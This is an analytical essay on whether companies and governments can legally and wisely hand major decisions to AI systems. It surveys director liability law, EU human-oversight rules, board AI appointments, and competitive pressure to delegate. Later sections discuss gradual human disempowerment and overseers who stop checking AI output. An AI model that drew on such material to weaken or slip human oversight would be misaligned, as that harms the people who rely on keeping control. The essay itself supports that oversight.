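About two-thirds of America's 500 largest companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to *AI In The C-Suite* (Mojica, 2026). The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts a company's business under the direction of a board and requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human. A company's founding document can give the board's powers to someone else, but only to a "person or persons". Shareholders therefore probably couldn't replace the board with software, even if they all wanted to.

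The rules on officers, such as the chief executive, don't mention natural persons, so a company may have more freedom to give software a chief executive's work than a director's, as long as the board still directs it. But if a merger needs a shareholder vote, the full board has to approve it first and can't delegate that approval, even to a committee of its own members.

Courts seldom punish directors for decisions that turn out badly. Under the business judgment rule, an American court upholds a decision that directors made in good faith, without a conflict of interest and with the care of a reasonably prudent person (Langenbucher, 2024, *AI Judgment Rule(s)*). Directors have to inform themselves, but they needn't collect every available fact, and they may rely on experience and intuition. Directors who studied the competitor properly would not be liable just because the battery market changed.

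The best-known limit comes from *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved its sale at a two-hour meeting without a valuation study, and Delaware's Supreme Court held that they had not informed themselves. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018), the case entitles a board to "good faith, not blind reliance" on what others tell it. A board that approved an AI system's bid in two hours without asking where the price came from would be in a similar position.

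Montagnani and Passador (2026) conclude that courts should defer to directors only where AI informs their judgement instead of replacing it. They argue that a rule meant to protect directors' discretion would otherwise protect directors who had given it up.

### Whether an AI counts as an expert

Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees or committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts, if the company chose the experts with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the experts' competence. Uebler (2010) notes that boards often have to rely on investment bankers and other specialists to value a company.

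An AI fits none of these categories, Mojica argues, and every case so far has concerned information that people produced. An article on the legal site Mondaq concludes that a board has to rely on AI through the people who use and check it.

If an investment bank uses a model to value the competitor at $12 billion and signs the report, the law probably protects directors who rely on it. It probably doesn't protect them if they get the same figure by asking the same model themselves. This distinction makes sense if the bankers check the model's work, but a banker who signs without checking only adds someone who can be sued. Directors without this protection aren't automatically liable, because they can still invoke the business judgment rule.

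Langenbucher considers whether a board should treat AI as a tool or as an expert. If it is a tool like a spreadsheet, the board need only make sure that it is up to market standard and use it properly. If it is like an expert, the board should question it. She finds neither comparison convincing, because directors can ask a human expert what causes a result, while an opaque model may only report correlations. Language models now answer such questions at length, so the objection is weaker than it was in 2024, although a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its conclusion.

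German courts offer a more practical test. In the case she describes, executives followed a lawyer's plan for raising capital that the courts later found illegal. The executives couldn't simply blame the lawyer, because they had a duty to check that the advice was plausible given what they themselves knew. Directors could apply the same check to a machine's valuation without understanding how the machine works.

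Delaware directors must also make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious problems, a duty named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) explains that when the system uses AI, directors needn't understand how the AI works but must try to validate and supervise it. Mojica worries that this is too lenient. If a company's software detected only 40% of illegal payments, the board might still escape liability, because courts look for a systematic failure of oversight.

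### Britain, Australia and South Africa

British law is looser about who may be a director. The explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* say that a company needs at least one human director, but the others can be any legal person, including another company. Parliament passed a ban on most corporate directors in 2015, but Burness Paull's *Appointing and resigning company directors* says it has not taken effect. A British company could therefore appoint a second company to its board and let software decide how that company votes. The second company would also need a human director, who would have to answer for those votes.

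British directors also have a duty to exercise independent judgement. They may give weight to advice from someone with greater expertise, but only after considering it critically. According to Mondaq, a director who treats an AI's output as decisive may breach that duty.

In March 2026 the Australian judge Michael Lee decided *ASIC v Bekier*, a case about former directors and officers of the casino company Star Entertainment. The Institute of Directors' *AI in the boardroom* (2026) reports that he saw "nothing objectionable" in using AI to help with board papers. But he held that directors' duties are personal and can't be delegated, so courts will look at what each director actually knew. A director who read only an AI summary of a 1,000-page file would be judged on that basis.

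South Africa has no law specifically requiring boards to oversee AI, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). The country's main guidance is the Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (2025), a voluntary code that took effect for financial years starting in 2026. The code defines accountability as accepting the duty to answer for the results of one's responsibilities, "even those that have been delegated". It calls for human oversight of AI and a way to override the AI, both in proportion to the risk.

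Under that definition, the manufacturer's chair must answer for the AI's purchase as if she had made it herself. This formally closes the gap in accountability, but she can still defend only the decision to delegate, not the purchase that lost $9 billion.

### At fault for not asking

If AI forecasts keep improving, shareholders may one day sue directors for ignoring them. Langenbucher already sees a risk in neglecting a tool that may become standard in the market. In *Can a Board of Directors Breach their Duties by Ignoring AI?*, the Canadian law firm Lawson Lundell answers "increasingly yes", but it is mainly concerned with boards that fail to oversee their company's AI rather than boards that fail to consult one.

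An American appeals court faced a similar question in 1932. It held the owner of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm, partly because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

Boards have more protection than tugboat owners, because under the business judgment rule directors aren't liable for ordinary carelessness. Shareholders suing a board for not consulting an AI would also have to show that its advice would have changed the result. They could test a model on the papers the board had at the time, but its training data might include the outcome. And if the model's advice varied from run to run, nobody could say what advice the directors would have received.

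The claim is most plausible where AI is cheap and its value is obvious. A board that had no person or machine read the competitor's 40,000 contracts would struggle to defend itself if one of them contained a ruinous debt. The claim is much weaker for deciding whether to buy the competitor, since experiments suggest that advice from a machine can make human decisions worse.

### Human oversight in the EU

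Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Companies that make these systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system safely. The companies must also help these people stay alert to automation bias.

This duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems in the first group on the market by December 2027 will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

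High-risk uses include screening job applicants, marking school exams and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). The list doesn't include buying a competitor, dividing capital between a bank's divisions or setting interest rates. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes. The oversight duty would probably cover a machine that chose which factory workers to dismiss, but not one that decided to close the factory. It might also cover software that ranked candidates for chief executive, since that is recruitment.

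The Act's oversight duty aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so it makes sense that it doesn't cover shareholders' losses. But a factory closure can harm far more people than a rejected loan. The duty also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company might comply even if its reviewers rarely override the AI.

### Whether a machine can be responsible

A training slide attributed to IBM in 1979 said that a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. The philosopher Andreas Matthias developed a related idea in 2004, which he called the responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. For the failed purchase, the argument would run as follows:

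1. People can hold a decision-maker responsible only if they can punish or shame it in a way that matters to it.
2. Nothing matters to a machine in that way. Mojica gives a legal version, noting that AI can't give sworn assurances and "cannot be sanctioned for misconduct".
3. The vendor's engineers couldn't have foreseen the purchase, and the directors didn't choose it.
4. So nobody is responsible for it.

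The third step is the weakest. The directors chose to give the machine its powers, and people are often responsible for a particular harm they didn't choose if they created the risk of it. For example, the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for a bite. The argument does show that nobody deserves blame for making the specific choice to buy this competitor.

It also notes that a director who fears disgrace may ask one more question before signing, and that this safeguard is lost when the decision passes to a machine, which has no such fear. Defenders of delegation can reply that punishment is only a way of changing behaviour, and developers can change a machine's behaviour directly. But developers can do so only after they have found the fault, and the shareholders can't force them to fix it.

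### Insurance, owners and the executives people have now

One proposal is to make the company that owns an AI pay for the AI's mistakes, as employers do for their employees' mistakes. This works well for outsiders, such as a supplier whose contract the AI broke, because the company would compensate them. But such payments don't help the company's own shareholders, because the company would be paying them with their own money.

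Making the vendor pay would help them more and would give the vendor a strong reason to be careful. But a vendor that risked a $9 billion claim on every acquisition would charge a great deal or refuse the work.

Insurance can spread the cost of an AI's mistakes if an insurer can estimate the risk. If an AI makes a $20 billion mistake once in every 1,000 decisions, a fair premium is $20 million per decision. But a company would need centuries of its own records to confirm such a low rate, so most insurers would probably cap their cover far below the possible loss.

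The most effective reply to the objection that a machine can't pay damages is that human executives hardly ever pay them either. Since 1986, the year after the *Van Gorkom* ruling, Delaware has let companies remove their directors' personal liability for careless decisions. Potter Anderson's *The Omnipresent Specter of the Duty of Good Faith* says many companies have done so, though directors can still owe damages if they act in bad faith. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* adds that company indemnities and insurance typically protect directors' personal assets.

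Still, executives have more to lose than money, and shareholders can't punish software in the same way. Fred Goodwin led the Royal Bank of Scotland when it bought ABN AMRO. The financial regulator took no action against him, and he kept a pension of more than £300,000 a year, but he lost his job, his knighthood and his reputation.

A company could preserve some of this by naming one director to adopt each of the machine's decisions as their own and record the reasons. *Directors ‘should be liable’ for AI boardroom use* (Hinks, 2026) reports that two Italian professors want to go further and hold directors liable if they can't show that they understood and documented AI's role. But naming a director helps only if that person has the time and knowledge to reject a decision. Otherwise they become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the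 blame for a system they barely controlled.

### The dispute of November 2026

The dispute that followed the Axios report on Anthropic of 25 November 2026 centred on who has the right to decide, a question that even perfect insurance and a well-informed director wouldn't settle. According to Mills, supporters of handing authority to superintelligent AI think that refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once it can clearly cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told her that expecting a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone there welcomed one.

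Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that handing governance to AI would be "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He compared it to autocracy, which he said he would also reject even if it were more efficient. He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task such as designing a cancer drug, about which he had mixed views. He also accepted limits on letting AI build its own successors, and said that companies might need to slow some uses to give workers time to adapt.

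Two of Amodei's rivals, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, had already opposed a handover. Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", Castro reports, and had warned the UN Security Council in September about systems whose decisions people could no longer understand or control. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei about the slogans.

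The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks, which included support for turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Axios stood by its report. Amodei's denial and his earlier remarks can be consistent if life-critical decisions count as tasks rather than governance, but none of the executives defined where governance begins.

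The manufacturer's purchase shows how hard that line is to draw. The purchase is a task with a clear end, and shareholders who dislike the machine can sell their shares. But it also determines whether two towns keep their factories, and residents can't opt out. The shareholders' consent might make it legitimate to delegate decisions about the company's money, but it doesn't give the machine authority in the residents' eyes. The same objection applies to human boards, which residents didn't elect either, though they can at least confront a director and ask for a reason.

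On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a permanent rule. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he says that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and that elected governments must shape the technology's future. He wants countries to agree on four protections:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
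- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself without human direction, so his proposal isn't a rule for company boards. But because it says "always", no test result could justify an exception, and that separates him from anyone who would delegate once the evidence was good enough. People who hold the view Mills describes would answer that such a rule could lead to avoidable deaths if machines became much safer decision-makers. Burnham's supporters could reply that people can vote out a government that makes mistakes, but may have no way to take power back from a machine.

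## When institutions are likely to delegate

Executives who use AI nearly always make the decisions themselves, so Burnham's rule would change little in most boardrooms today. How long that lasts probably depends more on whether leaders have a reason to give up power than on what AI can do.

### What executives and boards do now

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI. A quarter of the executives didn't use it at all, and more than two-thirds used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. For a chief executive who works 62.5 hours a week, that is about 2% of their working time.

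Hours of use are a poor measure of AI's influence, though, because an executive can ask it whether $12 billion is a fair price in two minutes. The executives' expectations are better evidence. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Yotzov and colleagues report that they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Executives who planned to hand over their own decisions would probably expect a bigger change.

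Estimates of adoption also depend on what counts as adoption. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) applies its own scoring rubric to the largest American companies and finds that adoption has more than quadrupled since 2022, when it was 5%. It could still be far below 69%, presumably because the rubric requires more than someone at the company using AI.

*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that directors use AI to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. In April, Lloyds became the first company in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. At another company, a director asks AI to argue against every proposed acquisition. Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a deadlock, which is normally the chair's job. This comes close to delegation because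 breaking the deadlock decides the outcome.

Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs. It reports that 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions should stay with people. A vendor's survey may attract people already interested in its product, so the true share could be lower. The company's chief executive, Pippa Begg, told Birchall that giving AI a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap".

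### The appointments so far

In September 2025, Kazakhstan's government made an AI system called SKAI a voting member of the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the national sovereign wealth fund. The fund's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held during the rest of that year. SKAI doesn't sit on the audit committee or the committee for nominations and pay, which examine many matters before the full board does.

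The board has eight members, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, and decides by simple majority. SKAI's vote therefore changes the result only when the other seven members split four to three in favour of a proposal. SKAI could then block the proposal by voting against it and creating a tie, unless the chair has a casting vote. The chair is the prime minister, whose government owns the whole fund and chooses its directors. SKAI may have more influence through its analysis than through its vote, since the fund also uses AI to prepare recommendations for the board.

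Kazakhstan's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law, Birchall reports. SKAI was still on the board in mid-2026, but HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a draft company prospectus, describes it as an additional member "on a pilot basis". The fund told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that SKAI was an independent director, according to Mondaq's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors*, but the fund's own report lists four independent directors, all human.

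In February 2024, International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, made an AI system called Aiden Insight a board observer. The system could analyse data for the directors but could not vote.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI assistant called Diella minister for public procurement and promised that it would independently assess every bid for public contracts, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). There is little sign that this has happened. In an undated announcement, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister says the government aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. Diella acted as a spokesperson on 17 November 2026, when it presented a purchasing reform in a video message, according to JavaNews' *Më pak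 burokraci* (2026).

In October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a request by 39 opposition lawmakers to annul the decrees behind Diella's appointment. But the court also stressed that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). Rama holds direct responsibility for Diella, according to DW. The people who build and run an AI system can still be bribed, and investigators are looking into alleged bid-rigging involving the agency that developed Diella, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

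The start-up Skyfall AI has handed more of the work to AI, though in much smaller organisations. In July 2026 it planned to buy a small online business, let AI run it and double its revenue within six months. People would keep only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing documents and filing taxes, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*. By November it had bought three businesses, which a network of AI agents called Steve now runs. One has more than doubled its monthly revenue, another's is still 3% below what it was when Skyfall bought it, and the third is too new to judge (Stanciuc, 2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*).

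Skyfall supplied these figures itself. They measure revenue rather than profit, and a small business can double its revenue by winning a few customers. Skyfall calls Steve "the world's first AI CEO" in its press release, but a human owner still sets the direction and makes the most important decisions. A set of rules determines whether Steve may act alone, must tell the owner, must ask first or may not act at all. In the company's example, Steve can refund up to $30 without asking. This is a sensible way to limit the damage, but it gives Steve much less authority than most chief executives have.

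### When rivals delegate first

An institution that would rather wait may feel forced to delegate if a competitor does. Suppose two battery makers each earn $100 million a year while their executives make the decisions. A company that delegates acts faster and takes $30 million a year in profit from a rival that waits. But its AI also makes rare, large mistakes that cost an average of $15 million a year. If both delegate, neither is faster, and both pay for the mistakes. The table shows yearly profits in millions of dollars, with the first company's profit first.

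| | Second company waits | Second company delegates |
|---|---|---|
| First company waits | 100, 100 | 70, 115 |
| First company delegates | 115, 70 | 85, 85 |

Each company earns $15 million more by delegating, whatever the other does. So both delegate, and each earns $85 million instead of the $100 million it earned before. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here whenever the profit a company can take from a slower rival exceeds the average cost of its AI's mistakes.

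Companies may also underestimate the risk of a ruinous mistake, because even a machine that is too risky to use can go years without making one. During that time, competitors would notice how fast the machine is but not how dangerous it is.

But the table leaves out the option of using AI only for advice. Suppose a company that does this gains $25 million of the $30 million advantage, and its board catches most of the large mistakes, so that mistakes cost it only $3 million a year. If both companies do this, each earns $97 million. If one then delegated fully, it would take another $5 million from its rival but lose $12 million more to mistakes, leaving it with $90 million, so both companies would do better to stop at advice.

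The pressure to delegate depends on how much human approval slows an institution down. In share trading or missile defence, waiting for a person can lose nearly the whole advantage. In an acquisition that takes six months to negotiate, a board that meets for two days loses very little. Replacing directors and executives with AI would also save little on pay. If a manufacturer with yearly sales of $30 billion spends $60 million on its directors and top executives, replacing all of them would save 0.2% of sales.

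A regulator can also change the payoffs. If it charged each battery maker $20 million a year for delegating, both would do better to wait. Armies have no such regulator, so they would need treaties that each side could check. Checking would be difficult because software is much harder to count than missiles.

### Losing control a step at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that many such choices could together cause people to lose control of society without any AI seizing power. According to the paper, institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.

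If machines do most of the work, that need weakens. Factory workers can put pressure on a manufacturer by striking, but their town would lose that power if machines ran the factory. The residents could still vote for a government that promised to protect them. But companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, so the loss of economic power would spread to politics and culture. Any institution that limited automation to protect people would fall behind those that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people might eventually be unable to regain their influence.

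The argument is more convincing about how a series of reasonable steps could lead to an outcome nobody wanted than about whether the people in charge would take those steps. Executives decide what their companies automate, and they have little reason to start with their own jobs. When the head of Diligent, which makes software for boards, described its board bot to a chief executive, the chief executive spoke only of replacing other people: "I’d immediately replace a couple of my board members with AI" (Birchall calls the exchange half in jest).

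Owners can also change their minds. Kazakhstan's government could remove SKAI from the board, and Steve's owner controls its goals and permissions.

These are good reasons to expect formal delegation to be slow, but weaker reasons to expect people to keep real control. A chief executive can keep the title, the salary and the right to decide while following the AI's advice every time. Delegation also becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts. If a company dismisses its analysts and nobody on staff has valued a competitor unaided for ten years, the owners can switch the AI off but will have nobody ready to take over. The company could prevent this by having staff make a few decisions without AI each year, but under strong competition it would be tempted to cut that expense.

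### Which institutions will go first

Institutions are most likely to delegate early when decisions are frequent, measurable, reversible and urgent. Frequent decisions with measurable results provide evidence of how well the AI performs, and reversibility limits the harm from its mistakes. Urgency makes it harder to wait for human approval.

| Institution | Frequency | Measurable results | Reversibility | Time pressure |
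|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial institutions | Thousands of trades and loans a day, but crises are rare | Trading profits within days, loan losses within months or years | High for most trades, low in a panic | Seconds for trades, days for a failing bank |
| Firms | Prices and orders daily, large acquisitions perhaps once a decade | Sales within weeks, mergers after years | High for prices, low for mergers | Usually weeks or months |
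| Militaries | Thousands of targets in a month of war, but major wars are rare | Often unclear even afterwards | None after a strike | Seconds for missile defence, minutes for a nuclear warning |

Financial institutions will probably delegate first. A bank could let AI move money between trading desks under a ceiling set by the board, and measure the results every evening. Other firms come next, starting with prices, stock levels and small purchases. Militaries rank last on most of these conditions, although they automated some urgent defensive decisions decades ago.

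Urgency could change this order, because it gives a military a strong reason to delegate but no evidence that delegation is safe. A military that fears a faster enemy may hand over decisions sooner than a bank with much better evidence.

Decisions to make a large acquisition or go to war meet few of the conditions, so institutions are unlikely to delegate them first. Delegation is more likely to spread upwards from routine decisions. A bank might let software allocate 1% of its capital, then 5% after a good year, then 20%. Each increase could look like a technical adjustment, even though the last would give the software control over a large part of the bank's strategy.

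### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of when capable AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years, partly because they concern different things. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

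In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a different milestone: AI that outperforms at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Those dates assume the milestone arrives this century, so they leave out the possibility that it comes later or never. The word "every" also makes the test strict, because a single difficult occupation could delay the date by years. But the panel answered in April and May 2026, before the strongest current models appeared.

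Past forecasting errors are a reason to make the later dates earlier. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Eighteen months is a short test, and forecasters who underestimated progress last year could overestimate it next year, but the errors were large and mostly in the same direction.

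AI has become more capable faster than most forecasters expected, but institutions have tended to give it less power than enthusiasts announced. Altman wanted an AI chief executive in 2025 but had dropped the idea by July 2026. Skyfall's plan left people with little beyond paperwork, but four months later a human owner was approving the main decisions. After Diella's first year in office, there is no clear sign that it decides who wins contracts. These are only a few cases, and the people who made the promises gained publicity from them.

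### Why a capable machine may have to wait

Institutions may not delegate major decisions to AI until long after it can make them well. Suppose AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027, and the manufacturer starts running it alongside its board on ten major decisions a year. If the company widened the AI's authority in stages and saw no ruinous mistake, by the end of 2037 it could let the AI risk only about $670 million at a time, far short of a $12 billion purchase. Laws that require human directors could add further delay, since they don't change automatically when models improve.

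Directors who had watched an AI system outperform experts in law, medicine and engineering might trust it with an acquisition after very few trials. They could be right, but they would be relying on its success in other fields instead of evidence about acquisitions. Institutions may also delegate before AI is capable enough because they want publicity, fear falling behind a rival or believe a vendor's claims.

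Over the next few years, large institutions will probably keep a person formally responsible for almost every high-level decision while AI gains more influence over what that person decides. No law or public announcement will mark when control passes to AI, but an institution could watch for the shift by recording how often its leaders reject the AI's recommendations, and why. If a board rejected 20 of 100 recommendations one year and only one of 100 three years later, the AI might have improved, or the directors might have stopped checking. The company could find out which by planting a few flawed recommendations to see whether the directors reject them.
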